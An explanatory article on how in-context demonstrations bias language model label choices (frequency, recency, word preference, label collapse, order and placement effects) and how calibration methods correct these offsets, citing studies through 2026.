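# How In-Context Examples Bias Language Model Choices, and How Calibration Corrects Them

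## How examples in a prompt turn into a choice

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a user can write out two or three reviews with their verdicts, add a new review, and let the model supply the missing verdict. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the practice widely known. It calls prompting zero-shot when the prompt holds only an instruction, one-shot when it adds a single example, and few-shot when it adds more, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) calls the worked examples demonstrations. The query is the new input, such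 as the review without a verdict.

The examples in a prompt show the model what the task is, but the answer also depends on which labels they carry, how often each label occurs, and the order of the examples. Part of this effect is a bias that has nothing to do with the query. Calibration, as the term is mainly used here, is a family of methods for estimating that bias and removing it. A prompt small enough to work through by hand shows where this bias enters.

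### From prompt to answer

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, the paper that set out the problem and the best-known correction, open with this prompt:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The prompt has three components. The format is the template, here the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" and the blanks after them. The demonstrations are the two completed examples. Their order is a separate component because it can be reversed without changing the wording of either example. Format includes details as small as whitespace. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that an extra space at the end of the prompt changed the direction of the models' bias.

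The model takes in the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:" the word "Positive" gets a probability of 0.60 and "Negative" gets 0.04. The remaining 0.36 is spread over the other tokens, such as "Great", "Very" or a line break.

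Only two of those continuations count as answers. These are the label words, which stand for the allowed classes. To use the model as a classifier, one ignores the rest of the vocabulary and rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to one, which gives 0.60 / 0.64 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.06 for "Negative". The answer is the label with the higher probability. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, write the general rule as arg max p(y | x, C), which means choosing the label y with the highest score, given the query x and the context C. The context is everything in the prompt apart from the query.

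The rescaling can hide how little probability the model gave the label words. A result of 94% looks the same whether the two words together held 64% of the probability beforehand or less than 1%. When Guo and Yuan used "right" and "left" as label words, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gave some other answer in 45 to 74% of cases when the prompt held few demonstrations. Label words can also span several tokens. Qwen3.5 splits "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a program that checks only the first token will misread a correct answer. Adding the log probabilities of all the word's tokens avoids this error by scoring the whole word.

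### Log-odds

With two labels, a single number carries the whole choice. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log-odds = ln( P(Positive) / P(Negative) ) = ln(0.60 / 0.04) = ln 15 ≈ 2.7

The model chooses "Positive" when the log-odds are above zero and "Negative" when they are below zero, and zero is a tie. The raw and rescaled probabilities give the same log-odds, because the ratio of "Positive" to "Negative" is 15 in both cases. The log-odds also equal the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative", because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. The rescaled probability of "Positive" is 1 / (1 + e^−L), where L is the log-odds. For L = 2.7 this gives 1 / 1.067, or 94%, as before.

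Log-odds are preferable to probabilities here because influences on them add. Doubling the odds in favour of "Positive" always adds ln 2, about 0.7, to the log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. The same doubling raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises 94% only to 97%.

### A signal from the query, an offset from the context

A simple model of the choice now splits the log-odds in two:

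log-odds(query, context) = signal(query) + offset(context)

The signal is what the query itself contributes. The offset comes from the context and is the same for every query. Take an offset of 0.7 towards "Positive" and three invented reviews:

| Query | Signal | Log-odds with offset | P(Positive), before → after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing." | +2.0 | +2.7 | 88% → 94% | Positive, as before |
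| "Fine, but I checked my watch twice." | −0.4 | +0.3 | 40% → 57% | flips to Positive |
| "A complete waste of two hours." | −2.5 | −1.8 | 8% → 14% | Negative, as before |

The offset moves all three reviews by the same amount but changes only one answer. An offset of 0.7 flips exactly those queries whose signal lies between −0.7 and zero. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how many queries fall in that range, so the same offset can be harmless on a test set full of clear cases but greatly reduce accuracy on one full of close cases.

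Offsets of about this size occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues traced GPT-3's instability to biases towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common in the training text. They reported that these biases usually caused "a simple shift in the model's output distribution". With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive. When they required a probability of 68% instead of 50% before accepting "Positive", accuracy was 94%. A probability of 68% is a log-odds of 0.75, so raising the threshold to 68% has the same effect as subtracting 0.75 from every query's log-odds.

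However, running the model once on one query gives only the sum. A log-odds of 0.3 could come from a slightly negative review with an offset of 0.7, or from a slightly positive review with no offset. Separating the review's effect from the offset requires a reference point, an input or set of inputs for which the log-odds should be zero. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review in the prompt above with "N/A", and GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, a log-odds of 0.48. Other methods use different reference points, and their estimates of the offset can differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a neutral input looks like.

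This arithmetic resembles Bayesian updating, in which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the strength of the evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context learning in this form, with the model's prior preference as the starting point and the demonstrations as the evidence. In the split used here, the demonstrations help to set the starting point and the query supplies the evidence. The parallel also suggests that an offset is not always a mistake. If nine in ten reviews really are positive, a lean towards "Positive" is sound.

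With more than two labels, each label gets its own offset. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5-9B synthetic logic problems with three possible answers and scored each answer by the summed log-probability of its tokens. On one problem, whose correct answer was "true", the model scored "unknown" at −3.49, ahead of "true" at −5.89 and "false" at −6.18. The correction adds 3.25 to every score for "true" and 1.55 to every score for "false", and leaves scores for "unknown" unchanged. On this problem, that puts "true" first at −2.64, ahead of "unknown" at −3.49 and "false" at −4.63.

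Before correction, the model's top answer was "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems, and its accuracy was 33.3%, the same as chance. One fixed set of corrections, fitted on other problems without using their answers, raised accuracy to 60.2%. It made 371 wrong answers right and 102 right answers wrong. Because the correction has only two adjustable numbers, a gain this large is hard to explain unless the raw scores already held information about the individual problems.

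These prompts contained no demonstrations, so demonstrations cannot have caused the lean towards "unknown". The instruction, the template and the model's own bias towards certain words can all produce an offset, so an offset in a few-shot prompt may not come from the examples. Testing whether it does requires changing the examples while keeping everything else the same.

### When the context changes the signal

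The split assumes that a context biases the model equally on every query, but language models aren't guaranteed to work this way. Demonstrations can also make the model more or less sensitive to the difference between good and bad reviews, or reverse its response so that better reviews make a negative label more likely.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, make the point precisely. They write the gap between the model's log-odds and the correct log-odds as a sum of two terms, one that is the same for every query and one that varies with the query. As a workable approximation they then replace the model's log-odds m by

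w × m + b

where b is a shift and w a scaling factor. Most calibration methods, they show, fix w at 1 and adjust only b. That is enough when the problem is an offset. It cannot help when w ought to be negative, that is, when the model tends to score positive reviews lower than negative ones. In their illustration a two-class model starts at 30% accuracy. The best possible shift brings it to 50%, no better than a coin, while shifting and reversing together reach 80%. The case is not purely hypothetical. On a five-class sentiment task with eight demonstrations, a Qwen2 model went from 25% under the existing methods to 44% under theirs, a gain they put down to a negative scaling factor.

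An offset correction does not change discrimination, which is how well the scores separate queries that deserve different answers. If every positive review scores above every negative one, some threshold classifies them all correctly, even if the current one is far off, but if the two groups overlap completely, no threshold does better than chance. Guo and Yuan found both situations among 45 combinations of model and label words in which, with eight demonstrations, the model gave much the same label whatever the query. For each combination, they subtracted the average log-odds over the test queries from every score. This restored an even mix of labels in all 45 combinations but recovered accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores no longer held any information about the query, so an even mix of answers is poor evidence that a correction has worked.

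### Two meanings of calibration

The literature on prompts mixes two meanings of "calibration". Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, corrects the label scores so that an input with no content gets equal scores for all labels. They compare this to zeroing a weighing scale before use. Statistical calibration, the older meaning, is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) explain in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that a prediction made with 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time.

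Zeroing and statistical calibration can each hold without the other. Suppose we remove the offset from the three reviews above and then double every signal. A neutral input still scores zero and no answer changes, but the model's confidence in "Positive" for "Amazing." rises from 88% to 98%. If the model is right about such reviews only 88% of the time, it is now overconfident, though still zeroed. Conversely, a model that assigns 50% to everything on an evenly divided test set is statistically calibrated but useless. Dhar and colleagues note that methods like Zhao's aim to improve accuracy, not to make confidence trustworthy. In their measurements, extra demonstrations usually improved accuracy, but the gap between confidence and accuracy changed erratically and sometimes widened.

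### Assistants choose among continuations too

When an assistant decides whether to look something up, refuse a request or ask a person first, it is also choosing among possible continuations of a text. Alibaba's Qwen3 models open a reply with a special token exactly when they call a tool, so *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) could study the decision as the choice of that one token. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) compares the log-probabilities of four replies to the same request: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and an admission that the model cannot help.

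Refusal can take the same form. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models that learn to begin each reply with a token for refusing or a token for responding, which lets the user set how probable the refusal token must be for the model to refuse. Ordinary models have no such tokens, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of many refusal openings, such as "I cannot". Escalation is a choice between acting and handing the decision to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that an agent makes this choice implicitly with every tool call and every reply.

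If demonstrations can bias a model towards "Positive" or "Negative", they might also bias it towards "call" or "answer". So far this is only an analogy. Gong and colleagues found a strong default towards calling tools, but it came from the format instructions in the prompt, not from worked examples. The analogy may also be weak because a refusal can begin in dozens of ways and developers train assistants specifically on when to refuse and when to call. Only experiments that vary the examples and keep the request fixed can show whether examples affect these decisions, and whether the effect is similar in size for every request.

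## How frequent, recent and common labels pull the choice

The offset is one number for each label, but several influences can contribute to it. Zhao and colleagues found three in GPT-3, which they called majority label bias, recency bias and common token bias. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the figures for frequency and position come from a version with only 2.7 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use the three names, but tests on newer models have produced mixed evidence for the biases.

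### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to predict labels that are frequent in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues put four film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, into the prompt and tested the model on a set with equal numbers of both. When one label was more common among the four, the model predicted it far too often. A single demonstration is the extreme case, since the prompt then contains only one label. On DBPedia, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. The researchers attributed such drops to the model repeating the demonstration's label.

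The model also favored answers from the prompt when there was no fixed list of labels. In a fact retrieval task, it had to complete statements such as "Obama was born in" after seeing similar statements already completed. With four of these demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt. Some repetition is correct, because many people are born in the same city, but only 24.7% of the answers should have been repeats. At least a quarter of the model's answers were therefore incorrect copies from the prompt.

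Recency bias is the tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model heavily favoured "Negative". After three positive reviews followed by one negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative". The effect was milder in fact retrieval. The model gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it was correct, the second's 8.3 points, the third's 14.3 and the fourth's 16.1.

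Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of entries for each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across all 14 topic names, GPT-3's rate of predicting a name had a correlation of 0.67 with the name's frequency in Google's word counts. Frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation (0.67² ≈ 0.45). With only 14 names, it is also hard to separate the effect of frequency from that of other differences between the words.

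These figures are counts of answers, so a small offset in log-odds can look large when many queries are close calls. The offset's size is easier to judge from the sentiment prompt on which a threshold of 68% brought accuracy to 94%. GPT-3 must have ranked nearly all the positive reviews above the negative ones, and most of its errors came from a misplaced threshold. Adjusting that one number was enough to cancel whatever mixture of frequency, position and word preference had caused the bias.

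We can't tell from the same result how much each bias contributed, because only their sum shows up in the log-odds. Zhao and colleagues also used the test labels to find the best threshold, and someone with only four demonstrations wouldn't have those labels. Another set of demonstrations, or the same set in another order, would need a different threshold.

### Biases from the wording and length of the texts

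Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sorted label biases by source. Vanilla-label bias, which includes common token bias, is a preference for a label word regardless of the prompt. Context-label bias comes from the demonstrations and the template, and includes majority label and recency bias. They also identified a new kind, domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary of the texts the model classifies.

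Their example is a model that reads medical descriptions and answers "sick" or "healthy". Medical vocabulary occurs mostly in texts about people who are ill, so nearly any description pushes the model towards "sick", even one that reports good health. To measure this kind of bias, they replaced the query with a string of random words. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when the words came from general English. When the words came from a collection of tweets for testing hate speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, a log-odds of 2.9. It did so even though the strings made no sense as sentences and the collection has nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets.

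Domain-label bias complicates the split between signal and offset. It comes from the words of the query, so for any single tweet it is part of the signal. But almost every tweet in the collection contains words that cause it, so across the collection it acts much like a constant offset. The bias also depends on the label words. It disappeared when Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with the letters X and Y.

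Neither larger models nor more demonstrations solved the problem. Fei and colleagues ranked 24 datasets by the strength of the bias, and in the group with the strongest bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. On three tweet tasks, GPT-3 scored 51.5 out of 100 with no demonstrations, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with 16. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better on these tasks, across a range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

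The length of the demonstrations can also mislead a model. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts from the eight shortest examples of one class and the eight longest of the other, then sorted the test inputs into six groups by length. Five open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters did worse on inputs whose length did not match the demonstrations of their class, such as long inputs from the class with short demonstrations. The models had used length as a clue to the answer. The effect generally began at around eight demonstrations and tended to grow with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce it. Across four models of the same family, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the effect showed no consistent trend with size.

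Length bias of this kind pushes short inputs towards one label and long inputs towards the other, so it isn't an offset, and moving the threshold helps one group at the expense of the other. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with a different problem, the length of the label itself. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each below one, which tends to put it at a disadvantage against a one-token label. This disadvantage depends on the label rather than the length of the query, so it is closer to an ordinary offset.

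### Label collapse

Guo and Yuan tested the three GPT-3 explanations on a harder case, which they call label collapse, in which a model gives the same label whatever the query. Two of their five models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, generate text from left to right, as GPT-3 does. The other three are diffusion language models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several rounds: LLaDA, its chat-trained version LLaDA-Instruct, and iLLaDA, a separate model trained from scratch.

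Guo and Yuan tried 20 pairs of label words, including natural ones such as "positive" and "negative" and arbitrary ones such as "circle" and "square". For ten pairs of opposites, such as "strong" and "weak", they kept the film reviews from the positive/negative task and changed only the label words. They ordered the demonstrations in four ways: alternating labels, all of one label followed by all of the other, blocks of up to three, and random. Whenever the number of demonstrations was even, both labels occurred equally often, which ruled out majority label bias. They counted a condition as collapsed if one label made up at least 80% of the answers and accuracy was no higher than 60%.

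Accuracy alone can hide a collapse to one label. Suppose a test contains 100 safe and 100 unsafe statements. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 50%, about the same as random guessing, but it rejects every safe statement, while random guessing rejects only about half. If 180 of the 200 statements were unsafe, the collapsed model would score 90%.

Measuring each label's accuracy separately removes the ambiguity. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) divides the spread of these accuracies by the overall accuracy. On a balanced two-label test, a model that is equally accurate on both labels scores 0, and a fully collapsed model scores 1. Across 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks, Llama-2 models without instruction training averaged about 0.9 with at most two demonstrations and about 0.4 with eight. Adding more demonstrations made little further difference. Extreme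 log-odds are another warning sign. Guo and Yuan found that when the log-odds were above 3 or below -3, meaning odds of at least 20 to 1 in favor of one label, the model's written answers had collapsed in 92.5% of cases.

The figures below, from Guo and Yuan, are the percentage of answers that used the first word of the pair, with eight demonstrations in alternating order. A model that classified every query correctly would use the first word 50% of the time.

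| Label pair | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| safe / unsafe | 35 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| positive / negative | 89 | 50 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| strong / weak | 49 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 48 |

With four or more demonstrations, the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. The choice between "safe" and "unsafe" depended much more on the model. iLLaDA answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 combinations of arrangement and number of demonstrations, and Qwen3.5 answered "safe" at most 3% of the time. Llama-3 strongly favored "unsafe" with few demonstrations, but its answers became more evenly split as the number grew.

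The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they use the same film reviews. Four of the five models collapsed on "positive" and "negative", the obvious labels for a review, but all five could use the odd labels "strong" and "weak". Only the label words changed, so they must account for the difference. However, these models are small by 2026 standards, with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Guo and Yuan also used only one template and one fixed pool of demonstrations for each pair, so the list of risky words may not carry over to other prompts.

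### What remains of the three explanations

The evidence for common token bias holds up best, but not the claim that word frequency causes it. Guo and Yuan measured how strongly each model favoured one of the two label words without demonstrations. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and label pair that collapsed, the model collapsed towards the label it already favoured, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. When the initial preference had log-odds beyond 1, the direction matched in 24 of 29 combinations. When they also removed the query, leaving only "Answer:" as the prompt, the model's preference still matched the direction of collapse in 28 of the 37 combinations where they could measure it.

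Word frequency was a much worse predictor. In 14 of the collapsed combinations, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, but the model collapsed to the more common word in only seven. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, though Zhao and colleagues' correlation also rests on only 14 words. Unequal label length doesn't explain collapse either. Guo and Yuan constructed three new pairs whose words had the same number of tokens, and on two of them, "new"/"old" and "moral"/"immoral", four of the five models still collapsed. The models thus have their own biases toward certain words, but what in their training produces these biases is unknown.

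Even a measured preference only roughly predicts which label a model will collapse to. Without demonstrations, iLLaDA gave "safe" a probability of 61%, but with balanced demonstrations it chose "unsafe" for every query. In a further experiment with four labels, the model collapsed to the label it had favoured beforehand in only 144 of 435 conditions (33%), where chance would give 25%. With more labels, the demonstrations and the competition between words have more influence on the outcome.

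When demonstrations alternate between two labels, always starting with the first, an even number of them balances the labels and ends with the second. An odd number ends with the first label and gives it a majority of one. Recency bias and majority label bias therefore both predict that the model will choose the first label more often when the number of demonstrations is odd.

Where the answers did swing between odd and even numbers of demonstrations, Guo and Yuan found that the models tended to choose the label that had not come last. With "true" and "false" as labels, Llama-3 answered "true" to 79 to 91% of queries at even numbers of demonstrations from ten upwards, but to only 28 to 44% at odd numbers. iLLaDA switched between "new" and "old" with each added demonstration, choosing "new" when "old" had come last and vice versa.

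Guo and Yuan do not explain these swings. The models may be continuing the pattern of the labels: after "true, false, true, false", the next label in the pattern is "true", and after one more demonstration it is "false". This would also explain why the swings never appeared when all demonstrations with the same label were grouped together. But a model can follow the pattern and still use the query, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate these influences.

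Some results do fit recency. With "ancient" and "modern" in alternating order, three of the models collapsed to "ancient", but all five went to "modern" when the "modern" demonstrations stood together at the end. Results from random orders fit recency poorly. For six combinations of model and label pair, Guo and Yuan drew ten new random orders of eight demonstrations. Some of these orders almost certainly ended on one label and some on the other, yet the lean kept its direction in all 60 runs. Position can therefore matter, especially when a run of identical labels closes the prompt, but the last label alone does not reliably predict which way a newer model will lean.

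Majority label bias cannot be the general cause of collapse, because models collapsed on balanced prompts. It could still add to the offset when a prompt is unbalanced, but Reif and Schwartz found little effect from moderate imbalance. They varied the label balance of eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks, using Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Bias hardly grew until one label held at least seven of the eight demonstrations.

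*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found a much steadier effect in three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer, and GPT-4o and Gemini also looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, the share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. The exceptions were two X-ray results from prompts with only positive demonstrations.

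The two groups measured bias differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Reif and Schwartz measured how far a model was from treating the labels evenly, regardless of which label it favoured, and made each label the majority in turn. A model that gives label A an average probability of 60% is 10 points from an even split. If examples mostly labelled A raise this to 65% and examples mostly labelled B lower it to 55%, the distances become 15 and 5 points. Their average is still 10, so the pull towards each majority label would not show. Xu and colleagues tracked the share of positive answers, which does reveal such a pull. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't be certain that measurement is the whole explanation.

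Larger size and instruction training seem to weaken the pull of the majority label. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, tested them on sentiment classification using four demonstrations with unbalanced labels. The statistical association between the majority label and the model's answer was weaker in larger models and in instruction-trained ones. Results from GPT-4o and its competitors suggest that the pull persists in much more capable systems, at least on medical images.

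Majority label bias can also depend on the query. Xu and colleagues used demonstrations in which cancer rates differed between patients with light and dark skin, while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. The models' average rate of predicting cancer in new patients then differed between the two groups by up to 30 percentage points. For men and women in the chest X-rays, the largest gap was closer to 10 points, possibly because the models could tell sex from an X-ray far less accurately than skin tone from a photograph. A correction that subtracts the same amount from every query's log-odds would not change the log-odds gap between groups.

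## How much the order and placement of examples matter

Early language models could give different answers when the examples in a prompt were reordered, even though reordering doesn't change the information they provide about the task. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four film reviews and tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

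Order mattered even with only two demonstrations. The same model scored 88.5% when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% when the two were swapped. The worse prompt ended on "Negative", so recency bias may be the cause, though a single pair can't establish that.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, also varied the order of examples, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy varied less in larger models, but only on some tasks. On film reviews, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had an average accuracy of 78.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, while the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. On Subj, where models classify sentences as subjective or objective, the largest model's standard deviation was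 still 7.3 points. These figures combine results from several sets of examples, so order does not account for all of the variation.

Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the version half that size. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders of one set of examples by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger model did well on film reviews in almost any order, so its ranking may rest on tiny differences.

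Offsets would explain part of this. An order that pushes towards "Negative" helps a model that otherwise leans towards "Positive" and harms one that otherwise leans towards "Negative". Lu and colleagues found that most of the bad orders produced very lopsided answers, as an offset would. But when they applied Zhao's correction to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, average accuracy rose a lot and still varied widely between orders. Either the correction misjudged the offset for some orders, or order also changed how well the model told good reviews from bad.

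### Two measures of order sensitivity

Researchers now mostly use two measures. For the first, the standard deviation of accuracy over orders, they run the same test with the same demonstrations in several orders and calculate how far the accuracies typically lie from their average. The second, the prediction flip rate, is the share of queries whose answer changes when only the arrangement of the prompt changes.

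Reordering the examples can change many answers while barely changing accuracy. Suppose a model labels 200 reviews under two orders and 36 of its answers differ. The second order corrects 19 wrong answers but makes 17 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by two answers in 200, or one percentage point, but the flip rate is 36 / 200 = 18%. These flips may not matter to someone who only wants to know what share of a million reviews is positive, but they matter a great deal to someone whose own application the model is sorting.

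The direction of flips also gives information about the offset. If reordering only shifts the offset towards "Positive", answers can change from "Negative" to "Positive" but never the other way. With more than two labels, an offset shift alone still can't move some answers from A to B and others from B to A. Flips in both directions between the same two labels therefore show that the new order changed the signal too, or that the model's answers vary at random. A flip rate alone can't separate these cases, because it doesn't include the direction of the flips.

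Published flip rates are also hard to compare, because some studies count a query as flipped if any of several arrangements changes its answer. Testing more arrangements can raise this rate but never lower it. If three alternative orders together flip 18% of answers, the average for a single order could be anywhere from 6%, if each flips different queries, to 18%, if all three flip the same ones. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, avoid this problem by averaging over pairs of orders.

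### Order compared with the choice of examples

People who write prompts usually put more effort into choosing examples than into arranging them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of examples affects accuracy more than their order does. For each task, they built ten sets of examples and ran each set in ten orders, measuring accuracy on 500 queries each time. They measured the effect of order by the standard deviation in accuracy across the ten orders of a single set, and the effect of the examples by the standard deviation across the ten sets in a single order.

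There is no obvious way to match the orders of two different sets of examples, so Li and colleagues sorted every set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten shuffles to each sorted list. Among sets with two examples of each label, each shuffle also produces the same sequence of labels. Any effect of that sequence, such as recency bias, then counts as an effect of order, not of the choice of examples.

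Across 15 models, the average deviation in accuracy was 0.0197 for the order of examples and 0.0225 for the choice of examples. Both are about two percentage points, and the effect of choice was only 14% larger. The gap was wider on mathematics problems with free-form answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the figures were 0.0139 for order and 0.0220 for choice. They were almost equal on AG News, which involves sorting news by topic.

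Order mattered more than the choice of examples for two models. For GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the deviation was 0.0234 for order and 0.0198 for choice. For the other, a small DeepSeek model, the two were nearly equal. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and both DeepSeek models were more sensitive to order than GPT-5-nano in absolute terms. Within most families the smaller models varied more, but in Llama 3 the largest of the three versions varied most. Any random variation between runs would add to both deviations and bring them closer together, so the finding that order and choice are "about equally important" may partly reflect noise.

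The two-point standard deviation in Li's models can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 39-point range, because a range, unlike a standard deviation, grows with the number of orders tried. If accuracies were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 24 orders would typically be about four standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of two points would correspond to a range of about eight points. By this rough conversion, order sensitivity in Li's models was about a fifth of that in the worst GPT-3 case, though eight points is still more than many published improvements in prompting.

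### Moving the whole block

A prompt writer can also move the whole block of demonstrations without changing their order. Chat models usually receive a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, then the user's message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) put the same five demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. Only the end of the user's message comes after the query. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

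Demonstrations generally worked best early in the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, placing them at the very start of the system prompt raised accuracy by 18% over a prompt with none, averaged over the models. Moving them from their usual position at the start of the user's message to after the query changed more than 30% of the answers to question-answering tasks, without improving accuracy. The largest change Cobbina and Zhou highlight came from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which changed up to 45.5% of its answers on news topics. They give the largest swing in accuracy as 20 points in one place and 50 in another, so the percentages of changed answers are safer to rely on.

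Larger models changed their answers less often when the demonstrations moved. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, moving the demonstrations from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3's answers but fewer than 10% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. The best position also varied between models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better on grade-school mathematics with the demonstrations after the query, the position that most often hurt smaller models.

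Two summaries of the same article are rarely identical, so Cobbina and Zhou counted a flip whenever a summary's word overlap with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by more than 0.05. By this measure, nearly every summary flipped when the block moved to the end. But harmless rewording can easily change the overlap that much, so a flip rate near 100% doesn't show that summaries are more fragile than labels.

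### Flip rates in models from 2026

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial and open models from seven providers. The models rated 200 film reviews on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Each prompt had 25 demonstrations, five for each point on the scale.

To test order, they compared mixed orders with two sorted orders, one from the most negative review to the most positive and one the reverse. To test placement, they put all the demonstrations before the query, all of them after it, or half on each side. Both tests ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. A review counted as flipped if any arrangement changed its rating. The last column below comes from a separate check, in which they ran the same prompt twice at temperature 0.7, where the model picks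 tokens partly at random.

| Model | Order flips (%) | Placement flips (%) | Flips between identical runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 |
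| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 |

Reordering the examples changed at least a tenth of each model's ratings. With only 200 reviews, small differences between models could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the share of GPT-5.4's ratings that changed runs from 13% to 24%. But the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick is too large to be due to chance.

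Noise is harder to rule out as a cause of the flips, because Wang and colleagues formally compared flips with noise only for a third test, label order. In that test, they reversed the numbers on the scale so that 1 meant "very positive". Six of the ten models flipped significantly more often than they did between identical runs. The difference was not significant for Grok, Qwen and the two DeepSeek models.

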